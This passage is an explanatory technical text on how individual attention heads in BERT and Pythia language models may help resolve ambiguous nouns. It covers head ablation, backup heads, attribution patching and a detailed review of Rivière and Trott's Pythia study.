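Copying a later-layer vector for "bank" back into an earlier layer also helped. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes settles the word's sense too late to use it when processing the question. These experiments suggest that early processing plays a role, but like the whole-vector swaps, they don't identify individual heads.

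A more precise test would patch the outputs of selected early heads at the target word and also stop later layers from attending to the original cue. If the model's predictions then matched the patched sense, the early heads' output would be enough to determine the word's sense. Repeating the patch with the cue accessible would show how much of the patch's effect later heads can correct.

### Heads that cover for one another

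Disabling a head may have no visible effect because other heads provide the same information. Michel and colleagues zeroed the heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the part that reads the source sentence made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and in four of those cases removing the head improved it. They also removed up to 40% of the heads from a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, without a noticeable loss in performance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* gives their figure as 70 to 90%, but they report 40%.

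Heads can be redundant in two ways. Two heads in the same layer can both copy "furry" to "bat", but neither can respond to the other's removal, because they work in parallel on the same input. A head in a later layer receives the vectors changed by the removal, so it can behave differently, which researchers call self-repair.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied self-repair in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model predict "Mary". Removing all three lowered its preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

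A completely dormant backup has no effect when removed from the intact model, so testing heads one at a time cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues instead calculate

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Suppose removing head A lowers the preference for the right sense of "bat" by 0.1, removing head B does nothing, and removing both lowers it by 1.0. B's effect grows from 0 to 0.9 once A is gone, which identifies B as a backup for A. This method scored 0.941 at distinguishing the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

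The response can also change as more heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing, one after another, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. The backup response grew, and other heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Both changes help hide the effect of removing the heads.

When an early head is removed, most of the network comes after it and can compensate. Researchers should therefore measure sense separation immediately after the ablated layer as well as in the final predictions. If separation falls at first and then recovers, the head was contributing and later layers compensated. If it doesn't fall at all, another head in the same layer may have supplied the same information. Removing several heads together can reveal this.

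A large effect can be equally ambiguous, because it may come from another function of a polysemantic head or from unusual vectors that disrupt later layers. Heads can also make performance worse, and *Causal Head Gating* sorts them into those that help with a task, those that interfere with it and those that are irrelevant to it. An ablation shows which of these descriptions fits a head, but finding out what the head contributes still requires examining what it attends to and what it writes.

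### Estimating the effects of many patches

Patching every head is expensive. Testing 1,000 heads on 200 sentence pairs takes 200,000 patched runs. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all the effects for a pair at once. If M is the score being measured, a the head's original output and δ the change that a patch would make, the estimate is

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ gradient of M at a · δ

The gradient estimate assumes the score changes linearly with the head's output. Suppose the score is M(a) = 3a − a², where a is the head's output, and a changes from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 3, so the estimated change in the score is 6, but the true change is only 2. If a changes from 0 to 0.2, the estimate is 0.60 and the true change is 0.56. Replacing one sense with another may change the head's output by a large amount, so the estimate could be poor.

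Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add a correction for curvature through the whole network,

½ δᵀHδ

where H contains the second derivatives of the score. In the first example, H is −2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−2) × 2 = −4, which turns the estimate of 6 into the true value of 2. In real networks the correction is only approximate. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applied it in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

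Zhang and Wang recommend estimating every head's effect with the gradient, flagging heads whose correction would be large compared with the estimate, and correcting only those. In the example, the ratio is 4/6, or 0.67, which is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable. Early heads may need particular care because their effects pass through more layers. Investigators should then patch the most promising heads directly. Even a perfect estimate predicts only the result of that patch, so it has the same problems with backup heads and poorly chosen controls.

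### The missing experiment on BERT

No published study appears to have disabled individual BERT heads and measured the effect on word sense disambiguation. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT, they tested it on inference between sentences. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* also used general language tasks, and on two of them, disabling a random head improved performance on average. These results cannot show whether a particular head helps separate the senses of "bat".

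The closest work is *Breaking Down Word Semantics from Pre-trained Language Models through Layer-wise Dimension Selection* (2023), which trains masks to select the parts of BERT's attention outputs that best represent word sense. The masks act on vectors taken from the model, so, like probes, they cannot show whether BERT's later layers use the information.

An experiment could disable the 48 heads in BERT-base's first four layers one at a time and measure the gap between the senses of "bat" after every layer, with "armchair" and the other heads in the same layer as controls. To test whether BERT uses this gap, the experiment could also hide another word in the sentence and check whether BERT still predicts one that fits the intended sense.

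## A worked case: sense-related heads in the Pythia models

Rivière and Trott applied most of the procedure described so far to individual heads. They chose candidates by their attention weights, tested them on altered sentences, and then disabled them. Most of the work used two sizes of Pythia. Pythia-14M has 14 million parameters and 24 heads, 4 in each of its 6 layers. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. Here, (3,2) means head 2 in layer 3, counting both from 1.

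The best candidates in 14M are in layer 3 of 6, the middle of the network. In 410M, most of the candidates are in layers 1 to 8, the first third of the network. Only the 410M result is therefore direct evidence about early layers, although the effects in 14M are much larger.

Pythia suits this kind of study because its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points in training. A full run has 143,000 training steps of about 2 million tokens each. With 154 checkpoints of the 14M model and 20 of the 410M model, Rivière and Trott could compare growth in a head's attention to the cue with growth in the model's ability to separate senses.

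### Scoring a model against human ratings

The score uses the 504 noun pairs from RAW-C, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which the cue comes directly before the noun. For each pair, Rivière and Trott measured the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors at every layer. They then fitted the straight line that best predicts the human ratings from these distances, and calculated

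R² = 1 − E / T

where E is the sum of the squared errors of the line's predictions, and T is the sum of the squared differences between the ratings and their average. An R² of 0 means that the distances don't help to predict the ratings, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly.

For example, suppose four pairs have ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 and distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The best-fitting line predicts ratings of 4.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5. The squared errors add up to 5 and the squared differences from the average rating of 3 add up to 10, so R² is 0.5.

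At the end of training, 14M scored 0.15 at its best layer (3 of 6), and 410M scored 0.524 at its best layer (24 of 24). A model with 6.9 billion parameters scored highest, at 0.598. The largest model, with 12 billion, scored about 0.57, so 410M did nearly as well as the largest model with 3% of the parameters.

Rivière and Trott give human agreement as 0.64. This is close to the square of 0.79, the average rank correlation that Trott and Bergen found between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The 0.64 figure is a useful comparison but not a strict upper limit, because a single person's ratings are noisier than an average. On all 672 pairs, Trott and Bergen reached an R² of 0.66 using only whether the sense was the same and whether the word was a homonym or polysemous. They reached 0.37 using distances from BERT and ELMo together.

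R² has an advantage over raw distances for comparing layers because adding a constant to every distance, or multiplying every distance by the same number, doesn't change it. A layer whose vectors are crowded together can still score well if the small differences between them follow the ratings.

However, a head could raise R² just by copying the preceding word into the noun's vector. Adjectives that select the same sense probably have more similar embeddings on average, so the distances would partly follow the ratings. Calculating R² from the cue words' own embeddings would show how much of a model's score this copying could explain.

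### Following the heads through training

Rivière and Trott looked for candidate heads by averaging each head's attention weight from the noun to the cue at every checkpoint. In the fully trained 14M model, head (3,2) had an average weight of 0.76, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. Head (3,1) also stood out because its attention to the cue rose at about the same time as R².

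Most of the rise in R² came early, with jumps around steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, after 1.4% of its training, the 14M model had almost reached its final score. Larger models kept improving for much longer. In the 410M model, most heads with unusually high attention to the cue were in layers 1 to 4, with a few in layers 22 to 24. The heads whose attention most closely followed R² were generally in layer 1.

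Changes in the attention of certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in R² over training. In the 14M model, however, the logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85%. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it looks.

Many other things develop in these models at the same time. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models repeatedly for *PolyPythias* (2025) and found that probes for parts of speech, named entities and several other properties began to improve around step 1,000. They also note that earlier work found several kinds of specialised head forming in Pythia between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that such heads emerge after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Shared timing can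 help produce a shortlist of heads, but it is weak evidence that any one of them causes the improvement in disambiguation.

### The cue or the preceding word?

To control for heads that simply attend to the preceding word, Rivière and Trott first measured how much each head does this in general. If A(i, i−1) is the attention weight from token i to the token before it, the average for a sentence of n tokens is

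[A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

They subtracted the head's usual attention to the preceding token from its attention to the cue. For example, if a head gives the cue 0.76 but usually gives the preceding token 0.60, the excess is 0.16. They then tested whether the excess was reliably above zero across the sentences, correcting for the number of heads and checkpoints. In 410M, 11 of the 384 heads passed, including (1,11), (1,14), (6,5) and (23,8). In 14M, both (3,1) and (3,2) passed at some checkpoints, but only (3,2) passed at the end of training.

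This test checks for an excess but does not measure its size. With 336 noun sentences, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

The next test put a phrase with little meaning between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb" or "gaseous kind of atmosphere". Head (3,2) now attended mainly to "of", so it had been attending by position. It could still pass the subtraction test if it attends to the preceding word mainly when the current word is a noun. Head (3,1) still attended to the cue, as did several heads in 410M, including (1,7), (1,14), (6,4) and (24,8).

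Other heads, in layers 1, 2 and 4 of 14M, attended to "of" in the inserted phrase, although they had largely ignored the cue when it stood next to the noun. Rivière and Trott suggest that these heads may respond to very common words. High attention to "of" therefore doesn't always mean that a head is following position, and comparing the altered sentence with the original helps distinguish the two cases.

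The third test changed the cue's part of speech. It used the sentences in which a verb gives the sense of a noun, such as "He polished the case". It also used sentences in which a noun gives the sense of a verb, such as "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken". In 14M, the two kinds of cue were attended to by almost entirely different heads, most of them in layer 6. In 410M, heads (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) attended to both kinds. Other heads attended more to one kind, such as (6,5) to nouns and (11,2) to verbs.

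These sentences also put "the" or "was" between the cue and the target. A head that attends only to the preceding word will fail on them whatever the cue's part of speech, so (3,2)'s failure here adds little to the result with "sort of". The result for (3,1) is more informative, because that head could attend to an adjective across two inserted words but mostly did not attend to the verbs or nouns.

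| Head | Excess over usual attention to preceding word | Phrase inserted before the noun | Verb or noun as cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M (3,1) | At some checkpoints, but not the last | Still attends to the cue | Mostly does not |
| 14M (3,2) | Yes | Attends to "of" | No |
| 410M (1,14) | Yes | Still attends to the cue | Attends to both |

### The disambiguation index

With 384 heads in 410M, Rivière and Trott needed a way to combine the tests. Their disambiguation index is an average of five measurements:

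- how closely the head's attention to the cue followed R² during training;
- its final attention to nouns that give the sense;
- its final attention to verbs that give the sense;
- the strength of its result in the subtraction test;
- its final attention to the cue when a phrase comes in between.

The measurements have different units, so each one first becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a head exceeds the average head. The index is then

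(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅) / 5

The six heads with the highest scores were (1,14), (4,7), (1,3), (2,3), (6,10) and (1,13). All six are in the first quarter of the network. This is the study's clearest evidence that early layers matter, but the index mostly describes where heads attend and does not measure what they output.

An average can also hide uneven performance. A head with z-scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2.5 has the same index, 2.1, as a head with 8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, but only the first is unusual on every test. Someone looking for a robust head could instead rank heads by their lowest z-score, which would put the first head ahead, with 2 against 0.5.

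### Disabling the heads

To test whether the heads matter, Rivière and Trott disabled their QK circuits in the two ways described earlier, setting the query and key matrices to zero or returning them to their values at training step 1. The heads could still copy information from the context. In "He saw a furry bat", with one token per word, evenly spread attention gives "furry" a weight of 0.2, so a head that normally gives it 0.76 would still copy about a quarter as much from it as usual. The experiment therefore measures how much it matters which words the heads attend to, and may underestimate the heads' total contribution.

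In 14M, they disabled heads (3,1) and (3,2), separately and together, and used the other two heads in layer 3 as controls. In 410M, they disabled the six heads with the highest index, using a lower-index head from the same layer as a control for each. The table shows how much more R² fell when they disabled the target heads than when they disabled the controls, averaged over training. The shares are relative to the intact model at the same checkpoint.

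| | Pythia-14M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, average of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices set to zero: extra loss of R² | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| As a share of the intact score | 21% | 0.7% |
| Matrices returned to step 1: extra loss of R² | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| As a share of the intact score | 33% | 0.4% |

Dividing 0.03 by 14M's final score of 0.15 gives 20%, close to the share in the table. Dividing 0.001 by 410M's final score of 0.524 gives 0.2%, but this compares a loss averaged over all layers with the score of the last layer alone. The 0.7% in the table is the better estimate, although it was only marginally significant (p = 0.05). The effect is about 30 times larger in 14M, whether measured by the loss or the share.

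Part of that gap comes from the choice of checkpoints. From step 1 onward, 10 of the 19 checkpoints of 410M come before step 1,000, when there was little disambiguation to lose, compared with only 10 of the 153 checkpoints of 14M. Leaving out the early checkpoints might roughly double the average loss in 410M, though that loss would still be very small.

The statistics for 14M also make the result look more certain than it is. The target effect has a p-value below 0.001, but the analysis treats checkpoints from one training run as separate observations, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. The analysis also compares only two pairs of heads, so the target pair would have an even chance of mattering more than the control pair even if attention to the cue had nothing to do with a head's importance. The timing adds some support, since the two pairs began to differ around step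 1,000, when the target heads started attending to the cue.

Disabling target head (3,1) alone did more damage early in training, while disabling the other target head, (3,2), did more damage later. At step 2,000, disabling both did much more damage at layer 3 than disabling either one. By the end of training, disabling (3,2) alone did nearly as much damage as disabling both. Rivière and Trott call this kind of change "passing the baton".

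In the fully trained 14M model, the head that attends to the preceding word matters most, more than the one that can still attend to the cue when "sort of" comes in between. This makes sense for the original sentences, where the cue is always the preceding word and attending by position is enough. The ablations used only those sentences, because the altered ones have no human ratings. Head (3,1) might matter more with "sort of" inserted.

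In 410M, the loss was greatest in the first twelve layers. By the last layers, disabling a target head was no worse than disabling its control, except at step 1,000. Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads' functions overlap, which fits the redundancy among heads described earlier. Later heads may also attend to the cue and supply what was missing. Disabling all six heads at once would test the first explanation, and preventing later layers from attending to the cue would test the second.

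### The same model trained again

Because a result from one training run may depend on chance, Rivière and Trott repeated the first part of their analysis on nine more runs of Pythia-14M, which van der Wal and colleagues had trained with different random seeds. R² rose at similar checkpoints in every run, and attention to the cue changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

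The label "(3,2)" therefore identifies a head in one particular copy of the model. A researcher who disabled (3,2) in another run might find no effect, even if a different head performed the same function. Both layers are in the middle of the network, so the repeated runs don't provide evidence about early heads.

According to van der Wal and colleagues, the seed sets a run's starting weights and also shuffles the documents before the training software packs them into sequences, so no two runs see the same sequences. Rivière and Trott, however, describe the runs as seeing the same sequence of training text from different starting weights. Either the starting weights or the training sequences could determine which layer the head appears in.

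Results in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggest that many of these heads may simply attend to the preceding token. Trott measured this attention in ordinary stories, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. In 14M, the heads that attended most strongly to the preceding token also formed in layer 3 or layer 4. Across all four sizes, strong attention to the preceding token emerged at around step 1,000, and a single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the maximum level of this attention.

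The match in place and time is what we would expect if the two studies had found the same heads, but it doesn't prove that they did, because Trott looked only at attention and used different text. Rivière and Trott did not repeat the "sort of" test or the ablations on the other seeds. The test would show which runs have a head like (3,1). Ablations on other seeds would also provide independent evidence of an effect, which more checkpoints from the same run cannot provide.

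Trott argues that researchers should specify in what respect a finding carries over to other models. Heads in two models might have the same function, emerge at the same time, occupy similar positions, connect to similar components or have similar weights. For the heads studied here, there is good evidence that the time of emergence carries over and limited evidence that position does. Rivière and Trott tested the effect of disabling heads in only one run of each model size, so it is not yet clear whether the heads' function carries over.

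### Ambiguous nouns or any modified noun

Rivière and Trott leave open whether these heads are specific to ambiguous words. A head that links every noun to its modifier would attend from "lamb" to "marinated", but it would also attend to "marinated" from "pork", which has only one ordinary sense.

One of their own experiments makes this broader role plausible. They compared the probability that the model gives to a phrase such as "wooden beam" with the probability of "beam wooden", using

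log[p(original order) / p(reversed order)]

Across the seeds, this preference for the normal order changed sharply at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and it predicted R² better than the training step did. The models were therefore learning how modifiers and nouns combine around the time they began to separate senses. As with the attention weights, shared timing doesn't show that one depends on the other.

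Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for doubt in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They studied how words take in context in ten models, including BERT-base and several from the Llama and Qwen families. They first estimated how much information each of 800 words carries on its own, by putting the word into 150 questions and measuring how far it shifted the model's answers from the average. Specific words, such as the name "Newton", shifted the answers more than vague or common ones.

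Next, Cho and colleagues put every word into the same 128 sentence templates and compared its vectors. The vectors of words that carried less information varied more between sentences, so these words seemed to absorb more from their context. Some templates produced odd sentences, so they repeated the experiment using only the grammatical ones.

An ambiguous noun may therefore take in more context because it is common or vague, not because it has two senses. The control word "pork" is more specific than many ambiguous nouns, so a head that attends to "marinated" more from "lamb" than from "pork" might be responding to the difference in specificity. Adding a vague noun with one sense, such as "item", would help separate the two explanations. If the head attends to "marinated" just as strongly from "item" as from "lamb", ambiguity is probably not the cause.

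Cho and colleagues also found that male names changed the vector for "he" more than the vector for "she", measured by the effect on the model's later answers. How much information passes between words can therefore depend on which words they are, and a head could act more strongly on some pairs of modifiers and ambiguous nouns than on others.

*An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* compared ambiguous nouns with all nouns in translation models. In Pythia, a similar test would be especially easy for (1,14) and the other layer 1 candidates, because the score such a head gives "marinated" when attending from "lamb" depends only on the two words' tokens and the distance between them. Researchers could calculate the scores for thousands of adjectives and nouns from the model's weights and check whether the scores for ambiguous nouns differ from those for other nouns. To get attention weights, they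 would also need the scores of the other words in the sentence.

### Judging the heads by the four requirements

The first requirement is that the sense can be read from the noun's vector. Distances between vectors follow human judgements fairly well in 410M but only weakly in 14M. The headline score for 410M comes from its last layer, so we can learn little from it about when the senses separate. But the ablations lowered R² in the first twelve layers, so some of the relevant information must already be present in those layers.

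The evidence for the second requirement, attention to the cue, is strongest for head (1,14), because it attended to the cue in every variation of the sentences. But no test has replaced the cue with a neutral word, such as "large" in "She liked the large lamb", so the head may be attending to any modifier.

No experiment directly tested the third requirement, that the head's output moves the noun towards the right sense. Rivière and Trott leave the value matrices and the residual stream to future work. The ablations in 14M provide indirect evidence, since the vectors matched human judgements less well once the heads could no longer attend selectively. A direct test would compare what (1,14) adds to "lamb" after each of the four RAW-C cues, to see whether the two additions for the animal sense are more similar to each other than to those for the meat sense. Running the same cues with "pork"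 would show how much of that similarity comes from the adjectives alone.

The evidence is weakest for the fourth requirement, that the model's behaviour depends on the head. R² describes vectors, and the study did not measure whether disabling a head changes which words the model predicts next. In 14M, the vectors in layer 6, the last layer, were less affected than those in layer 3. In 410M, the distances in the last layer depended no more on the target heads than on the controls. That result makes a large effect on predictions less likely but doesn't exclude one, because in the layer ablations that Scott and colleagues ran on Llama, predictions changed greatly while distances barely changed.

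No head in the study met all four requirements. The causal evidence is stronger for head (3,2) in 14M, but that head finds the cue mainly by position and is not in an early layer. Head (1,14) in 410M is in the first layer and finds the cue reliably, but disabling it and the other candidates had very little effect. The next experiment for 410M would be to disable the six heads together and compare the probabilities of animal and food continuations after "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb".
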